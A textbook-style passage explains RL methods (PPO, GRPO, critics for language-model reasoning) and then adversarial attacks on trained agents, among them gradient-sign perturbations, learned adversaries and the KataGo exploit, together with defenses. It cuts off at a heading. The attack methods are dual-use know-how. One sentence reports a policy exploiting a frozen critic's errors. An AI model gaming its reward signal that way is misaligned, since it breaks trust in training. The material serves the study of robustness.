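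The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here it is 1.97 for a repair and −1.97 for a run. The average update equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two action values, so learning is slow when the policy is nearly deterministic. If the operator repairs a Worn machine once in a thousand times, the average update is about 0.01, even though repairing is then worth about 10 more than running. Many programs therefore add a bonus for keeping the policy random.

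### Actor-critic learning

An actor-critic method trains a value function, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor. If the critic is correct, the TD error R + γV(S′) − V(S) is an unbiased one-step estimate of the advantage. The actor can therefore learn after every step without waiting for the full return. Murphy recommends that the critic learn faster than the actor, so that its values keep up with the changing policy.

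Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines the TD errors δ of successive steps:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is the one-step estimate at λ = 0 and the full return minus V(Sₜ) at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline.

That distinction determines how much harm an inaccurate critic does. A bad baseline makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct. When the agent bootstraps, the critic's errors also bias the updates, and collecting more data with the same critic does not remove the bias. For a Worn machine, the one-step advantage of a repair exceeds that of a run by

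−9 + 0.9 × [V(Good) − V(Worn)]

The true difference between the two state values under the coin-toss policy is 14.38. If the critic's estimate of this difference is below 10, the actor learns to stop repairing the machine.

For continuous actions, the actor can also learn from the gradient of an action-value critic. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a network that outputs a single action and shifts that action in the direction in which Q rises fastest. It can therefore learn from a replay memory without importance sampling. But the actor tends to move towards actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated values. DDPG's successor, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target. It also adds noise to the target's action and updates the actor less often than the critics.

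### Limiting each update with PPO

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the weights, and the data become outdated as the policy diverges from the one that produced them. Murphy gives a lower bound on the improvement from one policy to the next. The bound is a gain estimated from the old policy's data minus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two policies. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits this difference explicitly.

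Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler. Let ρ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â]

where clip limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the old policy repaired a Worn machine half the time. A repair has a positive advantage, so the objective rises with its probability up to 0.6 and then stays flat. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term, which still pushes it back up.

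Clipping lets PPO make several updates with the same batch of data, but it does not strictly limit how much the policy changes. Because states share the network's weights, updates for some states can move ρ outside the range for others.

### Writing text as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning for language models usually treats each answer as an episode. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the state, so it is deterministic. In tasks such as mathematics, the reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In these tasks γ is usually 1. The Markov property holds because the state contains the entire history.

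With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal Go positions. A table cannot hold an entry for every sequence, and the same long sequence will almost never occur twice.

The value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. If a token raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.7, its advantage is 0.4. The advantages of all the tokens in an answer add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. A perfect critic would therefore divide the credit for a correct answer among the tokens that made it more likely.

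### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

For a language model, the critic is usually another network of about the same size, which takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. For these reasons, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Its experiments used 64 answers per question. The advantage of answer i is

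Âᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and every token in the answer receives this same number. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so the advantage is 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 for each right answer and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the result depends on how the program computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by 7 instead of 8 gives +1.62 and −0.54.

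If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards vary little. If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in the first example are +0.75 and −0.25.

The group average estimates the value of the prompt but not the value of a half-finished answer. If a correct answer includes a mistake that the model later fixed, GRPO reinforces the mistake as strongly as the correction. Such errors tend to cancel out over many answers, since mistakes appear more often in wrong answers, but this takes more samples.

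### Is a critic worth its cost for long reasoning?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained with GRPO, reports that PPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of competition mathematics problems. The success of DeepSeek-R1 led many developers to drop the critic.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared critics' estimates with the success rates of many sampled continuations and found that the critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. In an example from *TPPO* (2026), a critic predicted a slight rise in value (0.036) where sampled continuations showed a drop. The error reversed the order of the advantages at two points in the answer.

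Kazemnejad and colleagues found that step-by-step credit still helped when the values were accurate, though the learned critics had failed to provide such values. A program can restart a language model from any partial answer, which gives it the kind of simulator that theorists assume and robots lack. Their method, VinePPO, samples several continuations from each reasoning step and uses their average reward as the step's value. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, it beat both PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems and reached their best accuracy up to three times faster.

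Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, argue that a learned critic can work if its training is adapted to long answers. They identify two causes of failure in ordinary PPO:

- Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which learned to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones scores that are too low. The resulting errors add up along the answer.
- With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end, so earlier tokens learn almost entirely from the critic's own estimates.

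VAPO first trains the critic on full returns from a fixed policy, and still uses full returns for the critic during the main training. The actor's λ instead depends on the answer's length l in tokens, as λ = 1 − 1/(αl). With the constant α set to 0.05, λ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The table shows average scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, for models with 32 billion parameters.

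| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO, another method without a critic | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The first rows show how much a critic's training matters, which weakens DeepSeek's comparison as evidence against critics in general. VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO is harder to interpret. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and VAPO includes an extra loss that imitates correct answers. Without that loss, VAPO's score falls to 54, so the critic may account for only part of the lead.

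*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) likewise argues that the instability that led developers to drop critics for long reasoning comes from how the policy is updated, not from the critic itself, and reports that small, low-variance updates reduce the instability. In one experiment, a frozen critic's estimates were the only reward. The policy first outperformed ordinary PPO and then lost the gain, as expected if it had begun to exploit the critic's errors. When the critic's estimates were reduced to a simple right or wrong, the policy matched PPO.

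The broadest comparison suggests that the answer depends on the amount of data in each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the number of episodes per update. They approximate how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction by

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, c is the alignment of the average estimate with the true gradient, and ν measures the noise. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the result above c.

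PPO's critic reduces noise but adds bias, so suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes per update, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO scores 0.30. With 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO scores 0.95. The two methods score the same at B = 1,500 episodes per update. Longer tasks tend to have a larger ν, so GRPO needs larger batches to match PPO.

The experiments mostly followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 answers per update, but GRPO led or tied with 1,024 or more. On longer tasks, in which the model typed commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. GRPO overtook PPO most often when PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping. With little bootstrapping, PPO usually matched or outperformed GRPO.

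Compute use followed a similar pattern. On the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. The language models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and each setting on the computer tasks was run only once. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution, which developers do not always have.

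These results help explain why some studies seem to conflict. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) found that a group baseline matched or beat PPO on standard control benchmarks, which is plausible when simulation takes little compute and batches can be large. A critic is more useful when each episode takes a lot of compute, as when a model works on a computer for dozens of turns. *S3AC* (2026) lists two recent methods that train large language models using PPO with only one answer per prompt, so no group average is available.

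### What remains without a critic

Dropping the critic removes bootstrapping and the danger that value estimates will diverge. Training still relies on function approximation, because the policy is a neural network that has to choose tokens in states it has never seen. In their largest mathematics runs, Wei and colleagues made 800 updates with 4,096 answers each. Even if every answer had reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, training would have covered at most about 13 billion states, a negligible share of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 1,000 tokens.

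Each update to a policy network also changes its action probabilities in states outside the batch, because all states share the same weights. Rewards measure only the answers the model wrote, so two networks can earn the same reward throughout training and still act differently on a new prompt. A better critic would not determine which network responds correctly, since it learns from the same answers, and developers normally run only the policy after training.

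## Small changes to the input that change the action

A change to the input too small for a person to see can make a trained agent choose another action. Whether it does depends on how much the change shifts the network's estimates of the actions' values and how close those estimates were before.

### How an error in the values becomes a loss

Suppose that every estimate of Q* is off by at most e and the agent acts greedily. At worst, the estimate for the best action is e too low and the estimate for another action is e too high, so the agent can prefer an action that is worth up to 2e less. It can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted losses then add up to at most

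2e + γ2e + γ²2e + … = 2e/(1−γ)

This is 20e at γ = 0.9 and 200e at γ = 0.99.

The machine example reaches this limit. When the machine is Worn, the action gap is 2.44, so errors of just over 1.22 in opposite directions, about 2% of the value, make running look better than repairing. An operator whose estimates stay wrong never repairs the machine and loses 24.41, which is 20 times 1.22. When the machine is Good, the gap is 12.71, so errors of up to 6.35 don't change the choice of action.

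Small gaps are common in tasks with many short steps, because the agent can often undo a wrong move. If a wrong move in a video game only delays all later rewards by two steps, it reduces the state's value by about 2% at γ = 0.99, which is 0.2 in a state with a value of 10. One such mistake hardly matters, but an attacker who can alter the input at every step can cause many in a row.

### Why many inputs make errors easy to cause

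A DQN for Atari games receives 28,224 pixel values at each step. Suppose the difference between two action values is a weighted sum of these numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and an attacker can change each number by at most ε. The attacker does the most damage by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one, which changes the sum by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

If the pixels range from 0 to 1, ε is 0.001 and the average absolute weight is 0.01, the change is 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.28. Each pixel changes by at most a thousandth of the range from black to white, but the total is enough to reverse a gap of 0.2.

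Random noise is much weaker because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the sum typically changes by 0.01 × 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.0017, which is 168 times less than with deliberate changes of the same size. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the score of an agent trained to play Pong, while much smaller deliberate changes lowered it.

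A neural network is not a weighted sum, but one built from rectified linear units is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and these regions are often large. For a small change, the gradient of the output with respect to the input can therefore stand in for the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image classifiers, uses this approximation:

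change to the input = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Training differentiates the loss J with respect to the weights θ. The attacker keeps θ fixed and differentiates with respect to the input x instead. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, and every pixel then changes by the full ε in that direction. For a policy, y is the action the network currently ranks highest, so the change makes that action less likely. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

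### Attacks on trained game players

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues report what they describe as the first study of such attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents. Kos and Song worked on the same question independently at the same time. Huang's group trained agents with the same network design on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using DQN, TRPO and the actor-critic method A3C. For DQN, they first converted the action values into probabilities with a softmax, because the greedy choice has a gradient of zero for almost every input.

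The attacks lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. An ε of 0.001 often cut the average return by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This ranking is tentative because the tests covered only four games and at most three agents for each game and algorithm.

A change of 0.001 is smaller than one grey level in an 8-bit image, which is about 0.004, so saving the altered screen as such an image would erase the attack. To use changes this small, an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program after the image had been captured and converted.

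Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. At ε = 0.001 the total is 28.2, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 inputs from black to white. These attacks reduced scores the most. In one example from Pong, the best attack within this limit drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

The attacker does not need a copy of the target network. Changes calculated for one network also lowered the scores of others trained on the same game, even when the training algorithms differed. Scores fell less when the attacker knew less about the target, but the drop was still significant in most games.

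The timing of perturbations also affects how much damage they do. When Kos and Song perturbed only the frames in which the agent's value estimate was high, about 120 per episode, they did much more damage than when they perturbed every tenth frame, about 125 per episode.

### The worst false observation as a decision problem

Each of these attacks tries to spoil the next action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* to find out how badly an agent can do over a whole episode. For each state s, it adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of observations that an adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)). The reward and the next state still depend on the true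 state, which makes this adversary different from an opponent who acts within the rules of the game and from one who corrupts the data during training.

In a POMDP, the probability of each observation is a fixed part of the problem. Here the adversary can choose the observations to suit the agent's policy. If that policy is fixed, the adversary faces an MDP of its own. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations it may show, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and its transition probabilities are

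P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

where ŝ is the observation it shows. Everything known about MDPs then applies to the attack. A deterministic best adversary exists, value iteration finds it in a small problem, and reinforcement learning can search for it in a large one.

Suppose an adversary controls the machine's gauge, and the operator follows the optimal policy and trusts the gauge.

| True state | Gauge shows | Operator's action | Adversary's reward | Next state |
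|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | run | −10 | Good (0.8) or Worn (0.2) |
| Good | Worn | repair | 5 | Good |
| Worn | Good | run | −4 | Worn |
| Worn | Worn | repair | 5 | Good |

The adversary's best policy is to always show "Worn". The operator then repairs the machine at every step, and its value is −50 in both states, the lowest possible.

An attacker who chooses the worst action at each step does less damage. Under Q*, the worst action is to repair a Good machine and to run a Worn one, so this attacker reverses the gauge. A Worn machine then keeps running and earns 4 a step, which is worth 40. The stronger adversary shows the true reading when the machine is Worn, so that the operator repairs it, and then makes the operator repair the Good machine for ever. Q* is a poor guide for the first attacker because its values are calculated for an operator who acts optimally afterwards. Sun,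 Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make the same point about short-sighted attacks, which spoil each decision separately instead of steering the agent into states where its future rewards are low.

### There may be no best policy

An ordinary finite MDP has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that this may not hold in a state-adversarial MDP, where an adversary chooses the agent's observations. A random policy may do better than every deterministic one, and there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an adversary is worth 100 without one and 0 with one. Tossing a coin in every state is worth 50 in both cases.

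The machine example also illustrates both results. The adversary can keep the gauge at one reading whatever the state, which makes it as useless as a broken gauge. An operator without memory can then again do no better than repair the machine with a fixed probability.

| Operator's rule | V(Good) | V(Worn) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the gauge | −50.00 | −50.00 |
| Always run | 61.43 | 40.00 |
| Repair 3% of the time | 61.81 | 42.51 |
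| Repair 11% of the time | 59.68 | 44.82 |

Repairing at random 3% of the time beats every deterministic rule in both states. The best repair rate is about 3% for a machine that starts out Good and about 11% for one that starts out Worn, so the operator has to decide which starting state matters more.

### When an exact table fails

The machine's failure doesn't involve a neural network, because the operator has the correct action values for both states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, give a similar example in which the observations are changed much less. An agent moves through a grid with a target that gives a reward of 1 and several traps that each give −1. Tabular policy iteration finds the optimal route to the target. But an adversary that can shift the agent's observed position by one cell up,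 down, left or right can make the agent enter a trap again and again and never reach the target. The agent's undiscounted total reward then falls without limit, although at γ = 0.9 its return could not go below −10.

They distinguish two weaknesses that such attacks exploit, one in the function approximator and one in the policy. In the first case, the altered input still contains the information the agent needs. When each pixel of a Pong screen changes by 0.001, the ball is as visible as before, and a better network would choose the same action. In the second case, the observation is false, and the agent chooses the wrong action because its policy relies on the observation being true.

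The two cases differ in whether the sets B(s) of different states overlap. If they don't, each altered observation fits only one true state, and some function of the current observation recovers that state. In the grid they do overlap, because two cells on either side of a third can both appear as the middle one. If those two cells need different actions, no rule based on the current observation alone can be right in both, even with better function approximation. The fake ball in Pong is an intermediate case, because a person looking at one screen might not know which ball was real but could find out by watching both balls for a moment.

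### Making the network less sensitive

Researchers first tried to defend agents by continuing to train them on perturbed inputs. Kos and Song found that this made their Pong agent more resistant to the fast gradient sign method, even at strengths not used in training. However, their map of the network's preferred actions for inputs near a single frame was still a patchwork, which a stronger attack could exploit. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues took a DQN trained this way and attacked it with ten small gradient steps instead of one. The agent scored 10 on Pong without the attack and −21, the lowest possible score, with it.

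Their own defense directly penalizes sensitivity. They prove that the adversary can reduce a policy's value by at most

2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in the action probabilities)

where the last factor is the greatest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any observation in B(s), and rewards count by their absolute size. A policy that barely changes within B(s) therefore loses little. The constant is too large for the formula to give useful numbers in most cases. For the machine it is 1,820, although the return can never vary by more than 150, so the formula is informative only if the probability of a repair changes by less than about 8% between the two readings. It does give a reason to train for smoothness.

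For DQN, the training loss includes an extra term:

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the action the network rates highest on the true input, and c is a small positive number. The term stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c on every allowed input, so it builds a margin into the *estimated* action gap around each training state. Finding the worst ŝ exactly is too hard, so one version of the method uses a convex relaxation to bound how far the network's outputs could move. If a* still ranks highest under these bounds, no attack within B(s), known or unknown, can change the action.

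The next table shows average scores when an attacker could change each pixel by up to one grey level. SA-DQN is the version trained with the convex relaxation.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, attacked | Actions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98% |

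In a fourth game, RoadRunner, the attack also failed to lower SA-DQN's score, but the guarantee covered only 48% of its actions, so a different attack might still succeed there. On Freeway, the defense lowered normal performance by four points.

For PPO, the corresponding penalty limits how far the average action can move when the observation changes. In tests on simulated robots, it raised the score under the strongest of five attacks from 734 to 1,224 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 884 to 4,690 on Humanoid. Scores without an attack also rose, from 3,168 to 3,704 on Hopper and from 5,271 to 6,401 on Humanoid. Smoother policies can thus score higher even without an attack, though they did not do so on every robot.

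### Training against a learned adversary

Smoothness addresses the weakness in the approximator. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used their result about the adversary's MDP to address the weakness in the policy. They trained a second network by PPO to choose the perturbations, with the negative of the agent's reward as its own. This adversary treats the agent as part of the environment and needs no access to the agent's weights. It was stronger than earlier attacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the best previous attack made the agent stop moving, while the learned attack made it walk backwards.

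They then trained the agent and the adversary in turn, a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). They also gave some agents memory by using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Memory should help because, against any fixed adversary, the agent's problem is a POMDP. In the grid, a POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect, although the policy only had to work against that one adversary.

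Memory helps the machine's operator in the same way. If the gauge is useless and the operator does not see the takings, repairing after every seventh run has a value of 66.29 when the machine starts in the Good state, compared with 61.81 for the best rule without memory. Counting runs helps because the adversary can falsify the gauge but not the operator's record of past actions.

The table shows scores on Ant, whose observation consists of 111 measurements. Sun and colleagues later introduced the attack in the last column.

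| Training method | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Attack by Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 | not reported |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 4,894 | 33 | not reported |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 | not reported |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
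| Training against Sun and colleagues' attack | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Memory alone barely helped. An agent trained only on unaltered observations has no reason to use its memory to check them. On Ant, the smoothness penalty helped far more than adversarial training, but adversarial training with memory did better on two robots with fewer measurements. On Walker2d (17 measurements), it scored 3,219 under attack, compared with 2,908 for the smoothness penalty. On Hopper (11 measurements), the scores were 1,224 and 1,076, and strengthening the penalty did not close the gap. Combining the methods gave the best result on all four robots tested, as one would expect if they address different weaknesses.

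### Why good scores under attack can mislead

The last column of the table shows that two agents that had seemed fairly robust lost nearly everything to a stronger attack with the same limit on the size of the changes. The earlier results had established little, because an agent that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A guarantee from a convex relaxation covers every attack within the limit.

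Sun and colleagues made their attack stronger by giving the adversary less to learn. The 2021 adversary has to output a change for every number the agent observes. This is feasible for a robot with 17 measurements but not for an Atari screen with 28,224 inputs, and the attack had almost no effect on Atari games. Sun and colleagues split the adversary into two parts. The first, which they train by reinforcement learning, decides how to shift the agent's action probabilities. This is a much smaller problem, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The second part uses the agent's own gradients to find an input that produces the shift, so the attacker must know the agent's weights.

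With this method, a change of 0.0002 per pixel reduced a DQN's average score on Pong from 21 to −21. On RoadRunner, a change of 0.0005 per pixel reduced the average score from about 46,000 to 0. Both changes are smaller than the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues had found was enough to halve many scores.

The agent trained against the new attack kept 2,986 points on Ant, much more than the others, but it was tested against the kind of attack it had trained on. A different method of attack could lower its score, as happened to ATLA.

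### Robust to what?

Every defense so far relies on a definition of a small change, usually a limit on how much each pixel value or measurement can change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects that this definition leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice. A slightly brighter screen alters every pixel by more than the limit, and shifting the picture sideways by one pixel does the same to pixels along edges.

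Korkmaz tested ordinary Atari agents with input changes that require no knowledge of the network, such as changes in brightness and contrast, blur, compression artifacts, and small rotations and shifts. These did about as much damage as a carefully computed attack. Shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other reduced the average score to −21.

Korkmaz also claims that robust training makes agents worse at handling changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Ordinary agents did better than two kinds of robustly trained agents, one of them SA-DQN, across a wide range of strengths of these changes. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made a robustly trained agent fail almost completely but hardly affected an ordinary one. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, even the smallest of these additions is three times the limit used in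 SA-DQN's training, so the result does not contradict SA-DQN's guarantees.

Korkmaz's explanation is that the computed attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, and training against them leaves an agent more vulnerable to changes in its broad features, such as overall brightness. But the evidence is mixed. When Korkmaz tested all the agents on BankHeist and Pong with changes strong enough to defeat ordinary agents, most of the changes defeated the robust agents too. Blur was an exception. It lowered SA-DQN's normalized score on BankHeist by only 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. Blur removes fine detail, so training to ignore fine detail may help there. The results support the claim that increasing robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another, but not that ordinary training is more robust in general.

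### Attacks and defenses in 2026

Trained agents are still vulnerable. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to choose each perturbation based on the previous ones. They report that their attack outperformed earlier learned attacks by about 3% on tasks that included Atari games and simulated football. An attacker who cannot inspect the target agent can train a substitute and calculate the perturbations on that, which again relies on attacks transferring between networks.

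Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adversarial training has been using attacks of the wrong strength. Perturbations compound over an episode, so attacks with a fixed limit are often too strong for the agent to learn anything or too weak for it to learn much. In their example, an agent on open ground can recover from badly corrupted observations, but on a narrow bridge the same corruption makes it fall however well it has trained. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, attacks there must be weak enough that the agent can still cross. If another route is nearly as good, attacks near the bridge can train the agent to take that route instead.

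The strength of the attack varies with the state. The attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least the best return possible under the worst attack, plus a fraction α of the gap between that return and the best return without an attack, where α is between 0 and 1. If the best return is 80 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 means the agent must still be able to achieve at least 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38. In large problems, a critic estimates the return the agent can still achieve at each attack strength, and the program uses these estimates to choose the strength.

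Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α produced policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths without losing normal performance, and that these policies outperformed those trained with a fixed or randomly chosen limit. The designer still has to choose α, which gives more weight to the worst case below 0.5 and to normal operation above it.

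## Unfamiliar states and corrupted training data

An opponent can make a trained agent fail by moving play into states that training hardly covered, without falsifying the agent's observations. An attacker with access to the training data can also change what the agent learns.

### Values where the agent has never been

Training fits a network's value estimates to the states the agent visits. The network's estimates for all other states are extrapolations, and there is no data to check them against.

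Suppose the machine can also crack, but never did so during training. Running a Cracked machine earns 1 a step, and a repair costs 5 and no longer works. The operator estimates the value of each action with a straight line, counting wear as 0 for Good, 1 for Worn and 2 for Cracked. The two lines fit the known states exactly, but for a Cracked machine they give 46.81 for running and 64.41 for repairing, when the true values are 10 and 4. If the weights stay fixed, the operator pays for a useless repair at every step and gets a return of −50. Both estimates lie within the range of possible returns, so a check for impossible values would not catch the error.

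A table would be no better informed, because its entries for a Cracked machine would still hold their initial values, say zero, and the first choice would be arbitrary. But an operator who kept updating the table would switch to running the machine after one failed repair. With the straight lines, the estimate for repairing has to fall 17.59 below its starting point before the choice changes, and each correction also lowers the estimate for repairing a Worn machine, which was correct at the start.

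Actions can be unfamiliar too. Q-learning's target uses the value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state, even if the data rarely include that action. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records never discovers which estimates are too high, as it soon would by acting on them. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues called this problem extrapolation error and showed that a DDPG agent could do far worse than the agent whose recorded experience it learned from, even though both had the same task.

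### Opponents that exploit one particular agent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to find such weaknesses in an agent they call the victim. The victim's weights are fixed, so the opponent faces an ordinary MDP, as did the adversary that controlled the machine's gauge. That adversary showed the operator false readings, but the victim observes the true state, which the opponent changes with legal moves.

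In one game between simulated humanoid robots, a runner has to get past a blocker. The runner had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps, and the adversarial blocker had trained for 20 million. The adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the experimenters replaced the runner's observations of the adversary with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99% of games. It had therefore been losing because of what it observed, not because the adversary was physically blocking it.

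Adversaries generally had to search for the particular observations that made the victim fail, because unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, although such opponents won 30 to 50% of penalty shootouts.

Adversarial policies did much better at sumo between humanoids, where the victim observes 24 numbers describing the opponent's joints, than between four-legged robots, where it observes 15. One possible reason is that small errors add up over many inputs, as in the attacks on Atari screens, but humanoids also fall over more easily. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that trained policies were still vulnerable to other agents in low-dimensional tasks with a fully observed state, so these attacks don't require a large input.

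Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary won by tripping the runner, which suggests that the runner had become harder to confuse. However, these robots were not very capable to begin with, and a much stronger agent might not have this weakness.

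### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

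KataGo learned by self-play. Its network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program searches a tree of likely continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The number of visits measures how much it searches. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

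The adversary used a similar combination of network and search, with two changes. It learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

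The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the experimenters barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

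They then trained a second adversary against this protected version, using 14% as much computation as was used to train KataGo. This adversary won with a different strategy that also worked against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

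The second adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. It then surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of rescuing the ring. When the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring, KataGo loses the ring and the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

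The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, so Wang and colleagues had not simply trained a stronger program. The adversary's win rate against KataGo also gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can win against KataGo than against perfect play.

### Why search did not correct the error

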